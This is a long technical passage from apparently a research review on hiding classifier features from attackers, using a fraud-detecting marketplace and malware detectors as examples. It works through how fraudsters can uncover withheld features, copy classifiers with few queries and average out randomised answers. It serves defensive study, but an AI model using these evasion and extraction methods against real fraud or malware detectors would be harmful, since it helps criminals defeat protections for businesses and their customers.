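An attacker can often find out about the withheld features. Sethi and colleagues wrote that "no amount of probing" would show that these features matter. This is true of the probing they had in mind, which uses invented inputs, since two marketplaces with the same deployed rule give the same answer to every order a fraudster makes up. But an attacker can also use natural inputs (complete records of real orders, emails or files), in which the withheld features already vary with the true class. An attacker can also discover or sidestep a withheld feature in ways that have little to do with the classifier's answers.

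### What real records give away

Suppose the marketplace records two warning signs for each order, a new account and a crowded device. The deployed classifier uses only the first, rejecting an order exactly when the account is new. Each sign is present in 90% of fraudulent orders and 10% of honest ones, so each matches the true class 90% of the time. The signs are also independent given the class, meaning that among fraudulent orders, new accounts are equally common on crowded devices and other devices, and the same is true among honest orders.

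A fraudster who changes only the device never gets a different answer. But suppose the fraudster has a pile of real orders, half of them fraudulent, and submits each one unchanged. The answer and the device sign agree when both match the true class or when neither does:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If the device had nothing to do with fraud, they would agree on only about half of the orders, or 15 out of 30. In this example, the fraudster can expect 24 or 25 agreements. An unrelated sign would reach at least 22 less than 1% of the time, whereas this one does so 92% of the time. About 30 orders are therefore usually enough to show that the device matters.

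The leak does not depend on the signs being independent. The answer and the device sign can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong about the order, which happens at most 10% + 10% = 20% of the time. They therefore agree on at least 80% of orders, however their errors are related. In general, if the deployed classifier is right with probability a and the withheld feature with probability b, then

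agreement ≥ a + b − 1

The defence needs a good deployed model and good withheld features, so the operator wants both a and b to be high. When the two classes are about equally common, high values of both make strong agreement unavoidable.

The number of records needed depends heavily on the share of fraud among the submitted orders. The next table varies only that share and keeps the same two independent signs.

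| Share of fraud | Crowded devices among rejected orders | Crowded devices among accepted orders | Orders needed for similar confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 18% | about 30 |
| 1% | 16.7% | 10.1% | about 2,800 |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | no number is enough |

In the last row, the fraudster can submit only their own fraudulent orders. Nine in ten of these come from crowded devices, among accepted and rejected orders alike, so the fraudster can't learn anything about the device feature from the marketplace's answers. To learn about it, they also need honest customers' orders, including the device information.

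A fraudster who knows which of those orders were honest doesn't need the classifier, because they can find the connection by comparing the device sign with the known outcomes. Limiting queries cannot prevent that. Queries help an attacker who has a mixed set of real records but no labels, such as a leaked order database or thousands of programs downloaded from the internet, because the deployed classifier supplies the labels.

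Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, studied the same effect as a way to reduce labelling. Their examples have two "views", such as the words on a web page and the words in links pointing to it. The phrase "my advisor" in a link is a weak sign that the link points to a faculty member's page. A program can collect pages that such links point to, treat them as probable faculty pages, and train a classifier on their text. That classifier can then label more examples for training the classifier that uses link words.

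They proved that co-training can raise a single weak predictor to any desired accuracy using only unlabelled examples. The proof assumes that the two views are independent given the class, and that the rule for each view is of a kind that a program can learn from randomly mislabelled examples.

For an attacker, the withheld features are the second view and the deployed classifier is the starting predictor, which is usually far from weak. If the views are independent given the class, the classifier's mistakes are random noise as far as the withheld features are concerned. The attacker can pair each record's withheld values with the classifier's answer and train a surrogate on the pairs. The result is an approximate copy of the hidden detection model, made without seeing any of its outputs. In the two-sign example, an attacker who knows that the classifier is right with probability a = 0.9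 can even work out how reliable the device sign is. If c is the observed agreement, then

b = (c + a − 1) / (2a − 1) = (0.82 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 0.9

Predict-Detect's split makes this easier because it comes close to meeting the conditions for co-training. The two sets of features are separate, each supports an accurate model, and correlated features are kept in the same set.

The theorem may not apply to real features. Blum and Mitchell assumed that each view could classify every example correctly, and they noted that their result made the independence assumption seem less plausible. But an attacker doesn't need perfect accuracy, and the lower limit on agreement holds without either assumption. Neither of the 2018 papers tests such an attacker, since the noise in the Anchor Points attack destroys the natural connection between features.

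Ali and Eshete (2020), in *Best-Effort Adversarial Approximation of Black-Box Malware Classifiers*, came closer to testing it. Their target classifier read the raw bytes of Windows programs and returned only a label. Its features were secret but not withheld. The attacker submitted 16,000 real programs and turned each into an image whose colours showed either the values of its bytes or how random they were. The attacker then retrained the last layer of a ready-made image classifier to reproduce the target's labels.

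On 11,810 other programs, the two picture-based surrogates agreed with the target 82.2% and 88.7% of the time. A surrogate with the target's own features and design agreed 80.1% of the time, so knowing the features didn't visibly help. But 83% of the test programs were malware. A surrogate that labeled everything malware would have agreed with the target about 78% of the time, assuming the target's 93% accuracy was the same for malware and harmless programs. A flawless detector built without any queries would have agreed 93% of the time.

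The experiment shows that an attacker can use a classifier's answers to train a model on features the classifier never computed. However, the pictures came from the same bytes that the target read, so they were not a separate view in Blum and Mitchell's sense. In a second test, agreement reached 97.1%, but the attacker used the target's own features, which were public.

### Copying a whole legitimate input

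An attacker who starts from a legitimate input doesn't need to know which features matter, because the withheld ones keep their legitimate values unless the attack changes them. For example, a fraudster who takes over an honest customer's account inherits its age and history, but may log in from a different location and has to send the goods to a new address.

In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov tried a version of this on PDFRate, then a public website for checking PDF files, and reported it in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*. The site ran 1,000 decision trees on each file and displayed the share that classified it as malicious. Its developers had described only 135 of the 202 features it used, leaving the other 67 secret.

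The attack copied as many feature values as possible from a harmless file into a malicious one. Šrndić and Laskov could set 35 features freely and increase another 33 by inserting text in a part of the file that PDF readers skip but PDFRate read. For each malicious file, they tried copying from 30 harmless files, compared the results on their own reconstruction of PDFRate, and submitted only the best. PDFRate's median score for 100 malicious files dropped from almost 100% to about 33%. When they also knew the training data and the type of classifier, it dropped to about 28%. PDFRate's developers had not published a cut-off, but under a simple majority vote at least half of the files would have passed.

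Not knowing a third of the features therefore didn't stop the attack. If PDFRate had withheld those 67 features, the attack would probably have got past the deployed classifier at least as easily, but it is hard to say what a hidden model would have detected. Šrndić and Laskov didn't try to change the undisclosed features but may have done so by accident, because PDFRate's features were closely connected. In one file, they wanted the author's name to have length zero, but copying the counts of letters, digits and other characters made it 11 characters long. They also say that their inserted text is trivial to detect for anyone who knows to look for it, so a withheld feature that measured it would have caught every file.

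They studied only attackers who knew most of the features. They knew of no established technique for an attacker who didn't, and left that problem to future work.

### A feature with exactly no effect

An attacker can also look for withheld features by sending invented queries, because changing a withheld feature never changes the classifier's answer. Suppose a fraudster finds that the marketplace accepts an order for $812 but rejects the same order at $813. The fraudster repeats both orders with a delivery address that doesn't match the billing address and gets the same two answers, so near that cut-off the mismatch affects the classifier less than one dollar of order value does. A decision tree might still use the mismatch for other kinds of order, so the fraudster repeats the test with several different orders. If the service returned precise probabilities, each test would take only two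 queries, because the probability would stay exactly the same if the feature were withheld.

An attacker who can adjust the order value dollar by dollar can get so close to the boundary that even a small effect from a withheld feature would change the classifier's answer. Getting that close is much easier than the search that Lowd and Meek proved to be NP-complete, in which all the features are yes-or-no.

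Sethi and colleagues expect the attacker to conclude that a withheld feature is unimportant. An attacker may believe that about an obscure measurement, but anyone who knows about card fraud would find it strange that a marketplace ignores where the goods are going. The marketplace might not record the match, might have pruned it, or might have withheld it. Pruning is the likely explanation if the marketplace ignores only minor features, but an attacker who has heard of the defence should suspect withholding if it ignores several that any fraud analyst would want.

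Predict-Detect's standard split assigns the ranked features alternately to its two models, which makes the withholding easier to recognise. An attacker with similar public data can produce roughly the same ranking and then test which features affect the answers. Alternate assignment leaves missing features throughout the ranking, whereas ordinary pruning tends to drop those at the bottom. A random split avoids the regular pattern but still leaves out about half of the best features, which is also suspicious.

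An attacker who finds a withheld feature may still not know its legitimate values, but these are often easy to guess. A fraudster who suspects that the marketplace secretly counts accounts per device will know to use fewer accounts on each one.

An operator could obscure the evidence by giving the withheld features small, meaningless effects on the answers. But the classifier would then depend on those features, which would remove the guarantee against invented queries. The 2018 papers do not discuss this approach.

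### What the operator's response reveals

The guarantee also covers only the deployed classifier's answers. Even if the hidden model never blocks an input, the operator eventually has to act on its warnings, for example by closing accounts, canceling shipments or asking for identification, and attackers may be able to see these actions.

A fraudster could turn this into an experiment. Ten accounts place orders from one phone, and another ten place the same orders from ten separate phones. The two groups match on every feature the deployed classifier uses, and the marketplace accepts all twenty orders. Over the next week, it closes six of the accounts, all of them on the shared phone. If the closures had nothing to do with the phones, all six would be in that group only about 0.5% of the time. The fraudster has learned about a withheld feature from invented orders, because the marketplace's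 later actions depended on that feature.

Retraining reveals less because it responds to many orders at once. A fraudster might send several hundred orders with one set of device values, check whether the classifier has changed, then try another set. The fraudster learns little more from each round than whether the orders raised an alarm, and each round may use up hundreds of accounts. But if the marketplace responds by moving the device count into the deployed classifier, the fraudster can detect the change with a pair of orders near the boundary.

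The operator can make its actions harder to interpret by delaying them, or by closing many accounts at the same time for different reasons, but more fraud gets through in the meantime.

### Experiments with secret features

The other experiments on attackers with incomplete knowledge also concern secret features. Suciu and colleagues ran one on a classifier of handwritten digits. They cut a frame of pixels from the edge of each image and let the attacker train a surrogate on the rest. The attacker altered digits until the surrogate misclassified them. The researchers then restored the frame and gave the altered digits to the real classifier, which used every pixel and which the attacker had never queried. Each row of the table gives the results of 100 attacks.

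| Pixels the attacker could see | Attacks that fooled the surrogate | Attacks that fooled the real classifier |
|---|---|---|
| about a third | 67% | 3% |
| about 62% | 86% | 7% |
| all | 80% | 80% |

In the first two experiments, 32% and 62% of the pixels appear to have remained visible, although Suciu and colleagues describe these as the shares hidden. The images are 28 by 28 pixels. Hiding a frame six pixels wide leaves 16 by 16 pixels visible, or 33% of the image, and hiding one three pixels wide leaves 22 by 22, or 62%.

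An attacker who didn't know all the features was therefore badly misled about the chances of success. But other limits on the attacker also made the attack less successful. Its success rate against the real classifier fell to 18% when the attacker could see every pixel but had only 70% of the training images, and to 10% when the attacker's surrogate had one layer fewer than the real network. Hiding pixels therefore probably explains only part of the drop from 80% to 3% or 7%.

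If the operator had instead withheld the outer pixels from the deployed classifier, attacks designed without those pixels would not have been at a disadvantage against it. The result is more relevant to the hidden model, since it suggests that a model with information the attacker lacks will resist many attacks. The effect was weaker in the Louisville group's own experiment with withheld features, where many attack inputs still fooled the hidden model.

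Suciu and colleagues also tested poisoning, in which an attacker adds misleading examples to the training data so that the classifier gets one chosen input wrong. Against a malware detector built on Drebin's data, attackers succeeded 3% of the time when they knew 20% of the features, 12% when they knew 60%, and 50% when they knew them all. Against a classifier of small photographs, hiding the edges made little difference. Attackers succeeded 63% of the time when they could see about 39% of each picture, 71% when they could see about 66%, and 70% when they could see everything. Hiding features helps only if the attacker needs them, and the edge of a photograph seldom shows what the photograph is of.

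Suciu and colleagues concluded that, for a linear classifier, keeping features secret was the most promising way to resist attacks. But their attackers worked entirely offline, and attackers who can query a system have often uncovered secrets that affect its answers.

KIDS, a network intrusion detector introduced in 2010, used a secret key, an idea taken from cryptography. The key affected both what the detector learned about normal traffic and how it scored new traffic, which was meant to prevent attackers without the key from designing traffic that would evade detection. *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (2015) showed, in two attack settings, that an attacker who can send probes and see the responses needs only a few queries to recover the key.

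*Randomized anagram revisited* describes a similar attack on Anagram, a detector that looks for unusual short sequences in network traffic. The attacked version used a secret mask to determine how it processed each packet. An attacker could recover the mask after sending chosen inputs for a short time, and could then evade the detector more easily than if it had used no mask. The paper also proposes a simple countermeasure.

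The key and the mask were secret, but every answer depended on them, so an attacker could work them out from the answers. Withholding a feature prevents this because the deployed classifier's answers don't depend on it. But the marketplace could still suffer the same kind of reversal as Anagram. If fraudsters learn about all three withheld features and imitate honest customers in them, the hidden model no longer detects them, and the marketplace is left with a deployed classifier that checks three features instead of six.

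### The dispute over Kerckhoffs's principle

Kerckhoffs's principle dates from an 1883 work on military cryptography. Sethi and colleagues argue that withholding features does not violate it, because the operator hides only which features matter, not which ones exist.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets a stricter test. It allows a defender to keep a small amount of information secret, as cryptographers do with keys. In general, the defender should be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker should not be able to learn anything about it by querying the system. Randomness that a classifier draws afresh for each input can qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

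Withholding involves two secrets, and neither is both hard to extract and easy to replace. The first is the list of withheld features. The operator can replace it fairly easily by making a new split, but an attacker can extract most of it by looking for features with no effect on the classifier's output. The second is how the withheld features relate to the true class. An attacker can extract this with natural queries, though not with invented ones, and the operator can't replace it. For example, once fraudsters know that honest customers seldom share a phone with a dozen other accounts, the marketplace has to find and test a new feature.

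The reply from Sethi and colleagues therefore answers only part of the objection. Telling attackers which features exist is more open than hiding them, but Kerckhoffs's principle also assumes that attackers know the defence. An attacker who knows about Predict-Detect has no reason to believe that a feature is unimportant just because it has no effect. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of a defence, and they consider tests against attacks not adapted to it very limited in use. The simulated attackers in the 2018 papers never tried to find or imitate the withheld features.

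Still, Carlini and colleagues were writing about defences meant to prevent evasion, which withholding features is not claimed to do. Many fraudsters presumably know nothing of the research on adversarial learning, and a hidden model that catches only those fraudsters may save more money than it costs. This is a weaker claim than saying that no amount of probing would help an attacker.

### When the secret holds

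A withheld feature is safest when the attacker cannot see its value in a mixed set of real records, has no other reason to suspect that the classifier uses it, and cannot imitate it by copying a legitimate input. The operator must also respond to the hidden model's warnings without revealing which inputs caused them. The marketplace's three withheld features meet the first three conditions to different degrees.

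| Withheld feature | Can a fraudster see it on honest customers' orders? | Would a fraudster suspect it? | Is it easy to imitate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery address matches billing address | with stolen order records | yes | no, the goods have to go elsewhere |
| Other accounts on the same device | no, the marketplace works it out from its own records | probably | yes, by using another phone |
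| Seconds spent at checkout | no, unless the marketplace's logs leak | perhaps | yes, by waiting |

The address match is the easiest of the three features to discover, and it was already a poor candidate for withholding because it is hard to imitate. The other two are harder to discover from the classifier's answers, but a fraudster who merely guesses that they matter can easily get around them.

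Malware detection is a harder setting for the defence. Anyone can collect large numbers of harmful and harmless programs, calculate almost any property of them, and submit them to a detector unchanged, so a withheld feature that depends only on the file is exposed. A reputation score that a security company calculates from its customers' computers is much better protected, because an attacker can't work out its value from the file and may not know that it exists. Withholding therefore works best when it most resembles the "feature hiding" that Sethi and Kantardzic say they do not advocate.

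## Does a smaller feature set make a classifier harder to copy?

A smaller feature set usually makes a classifier easier to copy, because the attacker has less to learn. Withholding features can still offer some defence by making the copy somewhat less useful, but it makes the original less useful to honest users by the same amount.

### Counting the unknowns

Suppose the marketplace now records 40 features per order and uses a logistic regression that returns probabilities. An attacker can solve for the model's parameters with one query per weight and one for the constant, so copying a classifier that uses all 40 features takes 41 queries. If the marketplace withholds 20 features and the attacker knows which ones, copying the classifier takes 21 queries.

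When a service returns only labels, an attacker needs several queries to measure each weight. Lowd and Meek showed how to do this one weight at a time when the features are numbers. The attacker starts with an accepted input and a rejected one, and changes the features of one to match the other, one by one, until the label flips. This finds a feature that affects the label in at most n queries, where n is the number of features. The attacker adjusts that feature until the input is almost exactly on the boundary, moves it one unit away, and measures how far each other feature has to move to flip the label back. In the earlier two-feature example, if an order on the boundary loses one new payment card, raising its value by $200 returns it to the boundary, so one card weighs as much as $200. Halving the permitted error adds roughly one query per feature.

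Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, pointed out that copying a model closely resembles active learning, in which a learner chooses the examples it wants labelled. Attackers can therefore borrow active-learning algorithms. One of these learns a linear classifier with d features from labels alone, in about

2d log(1/ε) queries

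where ε is the distance between the true and estimated weights after scaling both sets to length one. Halving the number of features halves the cost, which was low to begin with. In the researchers' experiments, nine cents' worth of queries at Amazon's prices was enough to copy most linear classifiers.

For other kinds of rule, the number of features can matter much more. Lowd and Meek considered rules on yes-or-no features, such as one that rejects an order only if it shows a particular combination of warning signs. An attacker can start from a rejected order and flip each sign in turn, which takes one query per sign. If the rule rejects any order that shows at least one of several pairs of signs, the attacker can test every possible pair, which means 780 pairs for 40 signs and 190 for 20. If the rule has no pattern at all, the attacker may have to try every possible input, about 1.1 trillion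 for 40 features and about a million for 20.

The number of queries needed to copy a classifier depends on how complicated its rule is as well as on how many features it uses. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with only two features. Two queries are enough to copy a boundary that is a single straight line through the origin. Adding line segments in regions where no real data lie raises the minimum to six queries, and adding more raises it to ten. An operator who withheld features and compensated with a more complicated rule on the remaining ones could therefore end up with a classifier that is harder to copy, but the extra difficulty would come from the rule.

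### When the attacker doesn't know which features count

A real attacker would see 40 features without being told that the marketplace ignores 20 of them. The simplest response is to solve for all 40 weights, which still takes 41 queries and gives zero for the weights of the withheld features.

An attacker needs fewer queries if only a few features affect the output, because features can be tested in groups. Suppose a classifier uses three features out of 1,000 and returns precise probabilities. The attacker changes all 1,000 at once, by random amounts so that the effects are unlikely to cancel out, and then changes only half of them. If the probability moves, that half contains a feature the classifier uses. If it doesn't, the other half must. Repeating this ten times isolates one feature. Finding all three and measuring their weights takes fewer than 40 queries, compared with 1,001 for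 solving the whole system of equations.

This doesn't help when the classifier uses 20 of 40 features. There are about 138 billion possible sets, so an attacker who checks only whether the answer changes may need at least 38 tests to identify the right one, and would still have to measure the weights.

Computer scientists have studied the same problem for services that return only labels. They call a function of n yes-or-no variables a junta if it depends on only a few of them, say r. Bshouty and Costa (2017), in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, showed that an attacker who chooses queries partly at random, and in the light of earlier answers, can learn any such function in about

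r log n + 2^r queries

leaving out constant factors. The first term is the cost of finding the variables that count. Given two inputs with different labels, the attacker changes half of the features in which they differ, keeps the half that contains the change of label, and repeats. With 40 features, this finds one that counts in at most six queries. The second term is the cost of learning what the function does with those variables. It can't be avoided in general, because the function might reject only one of the 2^r possible combinations, and the attacker may have to try nearly all of them to find it.

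Unused features therefore add very few queries. With 20 used features, 2^r is about a million, and adding 20 withheld features to the input raises the first term by only about 20. Similarly, AVHunter could find the few decisive bytes in a large malware file quickly only because it tested many bytes with each query.

The next table gives approximate query counts for the simple attacks described above. The second row uses the natural logarithm and ε = 0.01.

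| Deployed classifier | Uses all 40 features | Uses 20, attacker knows which | Uses 20, attacker doesn't know which |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, returns probabilities | 41 | 21 | 41 |
| Linear, returns labels | 370 | 180 | 370 |
| Rejects one combination of signs | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Rejects any of several pairs of signs | 780 | 190 | 780 |
| Any rule on yes-or-no features | 1.1 trillion | 1 million | 1 million |

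Withholding never raises the cost in this table. At best for the operator, the attacker's ignorance cancels the saving.

The number of features can also stop mattering if the service explains its decisions. Some services give a rejected applicant a counterfactual, which is the smallest change that would have reversed the result. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, worked out how many exact counterfactuals an attacker needs to copy a linear classifier. If the service measures the size of a change by straight-line distance, one is enough for any number of features, because the shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle and that direction reveals every weight. If the service instead adds up the changes in each feature, the smallest change usually involves only one feature, and the attacker may need 41 counterfactuals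 for 40 features or 21 for 20.

### Experiments that come close

As of December 2026, no known experiment measures how faithfully attackers can copy a classifier with features withheld, or varies the number of features a classifier uses within one data set to see how the difficulty of copying changes. Sethi and colleagues tested withholding, but they measured evasion and AMD, not the fidelity of copies. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) tested 180 attack configurations against three models each. It varied factors including the design of the models, the quality of the attacker's data and the number of queries, but not the number of features.

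Lowd and Meek's spam tests varied the features the attacker used and left the filters unchanged. The attacker chose words to change from a list of 23,000 or from the 1,000 most common. The shorter list cut the median number of queries from 261,000 to 25,000 against one filter and from 119,000 to 10,000 against another. The disguised messages needed somewhat more changes, with the median rising from 23 to 34 and from 10 to 12, though the researchers called the shorter lists "almost as good". The attacker was trying to evade the filters rather than copy them, but the tests show that an attacker can greatly reduce the number of queries by ignoring most of the features.

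*AUTOLYCUS* (2023) describes an attack that copies classifiers using the explanations they return. The researchers varied how many features the attack could explore against a logistic regression trained on census data. Allowing more than four improved the attack little, which suggested to them that the classifier relied on only five or six important features. If so, withholding a few of the others would do little to make the classifier harder to copy.

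An attacker may not gain much from knowing which features matter most. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the AUTOLYCUS attack on 30 combinations of data set and classifier type. One version chose which features to change using a ranking of the most influential ones, taken from the service's explanations, and the other chose at random. Using the ranking lowered average fidelity by 0.16 percentage points, well within the margin of error, though in a few cases it raised or lowered fidelity by about ten points. A classifier that ignored half its inputs would be a harder test for random choice, because about half of the changes would not affect its answer.

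Comparing different data sets doesn't settle the question either. Pereira and colleagues used data sets with 14, 22, 23 and 30 features. For three of their four types of classifier, TabKD's copies agreed least with the original on the 14-feature data set. For three of the four, they agreed most on the 30-feature one. Fewer features may have made copying harder, but the data sets also differ in size, subject and difficulty, any of which could explain the results. Within a single data set, removing features quickly shrinks TabKD's task. Going from 30 features to 15 cuts the number of pairs of feature ranges it tries to cover from 27,840 to 6,720.

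However, withholding features might make a classifier slightly harder to copy faithfully. *Attackers Can Do Better* reports that surrogates reproduce a model's correct answers much better than its mistakes, and a classifier with features withheld tends to make more mistakes. Suppose a surrogate agreed with the original on 98% of the inputs that the original got right and 70% of those it got wrong. If withholding lowered the original's accuracy from 93.1% to 89.4%, as it did on the phishing data, fidelity would fall from 96.1% to 95.0%. Even this small effect might not appear, because a simple rule can be easy to copy even if it is often wrong.

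### What the copy is worth

A perfect copy of a classifier is as accurate as the original. On the phishing data, a perfect copy of the classifier with half its features withheld would misclassify about 106 of every 1,000 web pages, compared with 69 for a copy of the full classifier. The operator's honest users would also see those 37 extra mistakes. An imperfect copy's accuracy can differ from the original's by at most the share of inputs on which the two disagree, so a copy of the reduced classifier with 99% fidelity would be between 88.4% and 90.4% accurate.

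Withholding features does protect them. A copy of the deployed classifier does not include the hidden detection model, so if a thief sold the copy as a fraud filter, the buyer would have no second model to detect fraudsters who get past it.

How much an attacker saves by copying a classifier depends on the kind of model. Shafran and colleagues argue that researchers often exaggerate the threat, because successful attacks on complex models tend to need real data or a huge number of queries. They estimate that labelling the 60,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 data set would cost about $2,400. One attack that uses no real pictures needs 20 million queries, so it saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. An attacker with 3,000 real pictures could pay up to 80 cents per query, but has to obtain the pictures first. This argument is much weaker for a logistic regression that anyone can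 copy with 41 queries.

Withholding features may even make a copy easier to use. If the marketplace's full classifier depended on the number of accounts per device, a rival without that information could not run the copy properly. A copy of a classifier that uses only account age, new cards and order value would work for almost any shop.

A thief with complete real records may also be able to train a more accurate model than the deployed classifier by using all the features, with the classifier's answers as labels. The new model could correct some of the classifier's mistakes, provided those mistakes are not too closely related to the withheld features. It would be more accurate even though it agreed with the classifier less often, so mainly honest users would lose accuracy from the withholding.

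For an attacker who wants a copy in order to plan evasion, transferability is a better measure than accuracy or fidelity. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) distinguishes it from the other two and defines it as the share of inputs designed to fool the copy that also fool the original. Any input that fools a perfect copy also fools the deployed classifier, whether or not that classifier has features withheld.

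Inputs that fool the copy may not fool the hidden model, and the attacker can't use the copy to check. But the hidden model has few chances to detect the copying. *PRADA* (2018) notes that attackers have an incentive to use few queries, partly because this helps them avoid detection. If a fraudster scattered 41 probes among 4,100 orders at the marketplace, and the two models disagreed on every probe, disagreement would rise only from 4% to about 5%. That is still below the 7% warning level, so the marketplace would get no warning before the attack itself.

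An attacker planning evasion may not need a copy, as the Anchor Points attack showed. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) covers classifiers whose accepted or rejected inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Without working out the whole boundary, the attacker can find an input that passes and is almost as close as possible to the one they wanted to send. A defence that made such classifiers harder to copy could therefore still leave them easy to evade.

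A copy can also help an attacker learn about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record, such as one customer's order, was in the training set. Magara and colleagues note that the queries used to build one copy can serve many such attempts. The copy cannot reveal withheld values that were never used in training. Withholding may also make individual customers harder to single out, since more of them will share the same values on three features than on six. But the copy could still reveal that a customer's record was in the training set, and none of these studies tested whether withholding makes that less likely.

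### An experiment that would settle it

The phishing data would suit a direct test. Researchers could split the 46 features in half, as Predict-Detect does, and train several types of classifier on all the features and on one half. They would count the queries needed to copy each classifier with 95% and 99% fidelity, both when it returns only labels and when it returns probabilities. Since many web pages are easy to classify, they would also need to report how often a model trained without queries agrees with each classifier.

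The test should include an attacker who knows which features the classifier uses, one who doesn't, and one who has complete real web pages. Comparing the first two would show how much protection comes from hiding which features are used. The third would show whether a copy can recover the accuracy lost by withholding features.

The researchers would also need a full-feature classifier that is no more accurate than the half-feature one, perhaps because they trained it on fewer examples. Otherwise, a difference in fidelity might come from how many mistakes each classifier makes. If an attacker who knew which features the half-feature classifier used still needed more queries to copy it than to copy this full-feature one, that would be the first good evidence that withholding features protects against copying.

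## How does withholding features compare with other ways of limiting what queries reveal?

Withholding features removes information from the deployed model, while the alternatives leave it in and make it harder to collect, by blurring the answers, releasing less with each one, or watching for people who collect too much. These alternatives can make copying slower or more expensive, but *OML* (2024) proves that they can't rule it out. If there are only finitely many possible inputs, an attacker with unlimited queries can submit every one and store the answers in a table, which is a perfect copy. If the inputs are continuous, an attacker who knows the general type of model can train a surrogate whose average error approaches zero as it trains on more answers.

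The proof also covers a classifier with features withheld, though not the hidden detection model behind it.

### Switching between models at random

An operator can make the answers less informative by training several classifiers on different subsets of the features and choosing one at random for each query. At the marketplace, one classifier might use account age, new cards and order value, and another might use the remaining three features. A fraudster who changes only the delivery address then sees an effect only when the second classifier is chosen.

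Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012), in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, tried this on spam. They compressed a vocabulary of about 250,000 words into 20 numerical features, then trained one classifier on all 20 and two more on random selections of ten. The simulated attacker knew the classifiers and shifted the features by whatever amount would do the most damage, with a penalty for large shifts.

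| Spam filter | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier with all 20 features | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Two ten-feature classifiers, chosen at random | 96.2% | 86.8% |

Switching lowered accuracy by about two points but saved about 21 points under attack. The researchers did not test either ten-feature classifier alone, so the gain might come partly from using fewer features. Their attacker had to shift every message in the same way and never sent a query, so the test did not measure resistance to probing.

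According to Sethi and colleagues, Vorobeychik and Li proved in 2014 that an operator with several classifiers should choose each with equal probability when facing targeted attacks, but should not randomise at all when facing indiscriminate ones. This is likely because an indiscriminate attacker can look for any input that every classifier accepts, whereas a targeted attacker may have to change one particular input a great deal before every classifier accepts it.

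*RHMD* (Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2017) applied random switching to hardware malware detectors, which examine low-level measurements of a running program, such as its mix of processor instructions. The paper first showed that attackers can copy a fixed detector even without knowing its settings. The attacker trained a surrogate for each candidate setting and kept the one that agreed with the detector most often. Agreement peaked when the surrogate examined 10,000 instructions at a time, the detector's own setting. The attacker could look for the type of measurement in the same way.

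Their new design switches unpredictably between several detectors. They report that it resisted both copying and evasion, and that it resisted better with more detectors and more varied ones. They support this with learnability theory, which studies how closely a learner can reproduce a rule from examples.

Two detectors are enough to show the idea. Suppose the operator uses each one half the time, and they give different answers on a share Δ of inputs. On those inputs, a copy that always gives the same answer can match only one of the detectors, so it disagrees with the service half the time. Overall,

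disagreement of the best fixed copy = Δ / 2

and no number of queries can reduce it. But this limit is usually low. If the detectors are wrong on shares e₁ and e₂ of inputs, they can differ only where at least one of them is wrong, so

Δ / 2 ≤ (e₁ + e₂) / 2

If both detectors are right 95% of the time, the best fixed copy can agree with the service at least 95% of the time. To push that agreement below 95%, the operator would have to use less accurate detectors.

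*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) finds a similar trade-off for altered answers in general, with honest users losing as much as the attacker does. If the alterations reduce the service's usefulness by a fraction ε, an attacker who trains a surrogate in the standard way cannot get closer than ε to the original model.

Random switching suits hardware detection better than the marketplace, because a hardware detector can check a running program repeatedly, while the marketplace checks each order once. Malware that fools only one of two detectors passes a single check half the time. If one failed check raises an alarm, the malware passes all ten of ten checks only about 0.1% of the time.

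Operators can also get randomness from hardware errors. In *Stochastic-HMDs*, Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh (2021) proposed lowering a chip's voltage until the detector's calculations occasionally go wrong.

### How attackers average out the randomness

An attacker can often defeat randomised answers by submitting the same input several times. Sethi and colleagues tested this on a randomised version of their 50-model ensemble, which accepted each input with a probability equal to the share of models that voted to accept it. For example, an input with 40 of the 50 votes was accepted 80% of the time.

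Randomizing the ensemble's answers reduced the effective attack rate by 22.9% on average across five data sets when the attacker trusted every answer. The researchers then had the attacker submit each input five times and keep only those that passed every time. An input with 80% of the votes passes all five times with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, while one with 98% does so 90% of the time. Repeating the queries raised the attack rate by 16.7%, leaving it only about 5% below the rate against a similar ensemble without randomness.

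The attacker needed five times as many probes to do this but may also have benefited, because the surviving inputs are mostly ones that nearly all the models accept. Those inputs are the hardest to recognise as attacks later.

Random answers can even reveal more than fixed ones. A fixed majority vote returns the same label however often the attacker submits the same input. When the label is random, the attacker can submit an input 100 times and estimate each label's share of the votes to within about four or five percentage points, so the service has in effect returned a probability.

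Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved a more general result. An attack that chooses its own queries still works when the operator randomises the answers, and the number of queries grows by only a logarithmic factor. The attacker repeats each query and takes the majority answer. Suppose the operator reverses each answer with probability ρ, which is less than one half, and the attack needs q different queries. The attacker gets every majority right with probability at least 1 − δ by repeating each query

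n = ln(q / δ) / (2 (1/2 − ρ)²)

times, rounded up. If the operator reverses a fifth of the answers and the attack needs 370 different queries, 50 repeats of each are enough for 95% confidence. An attack with ten times as many different queries needs only 63 repeats of each. Meanwhile, a fifth of the marketplace's customers would get the opposite of the answer it meant to give.

The operator could instead make the randomness repeatable, so that identical orders always get identical answers. A fraudster could then change the order value by a cent each time.

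### Random feature nullification

Random feature nullification blanks a different random set of features for each query. The classifier receives

(m₁x₁, m₂x₂, …, mₙxₙ)

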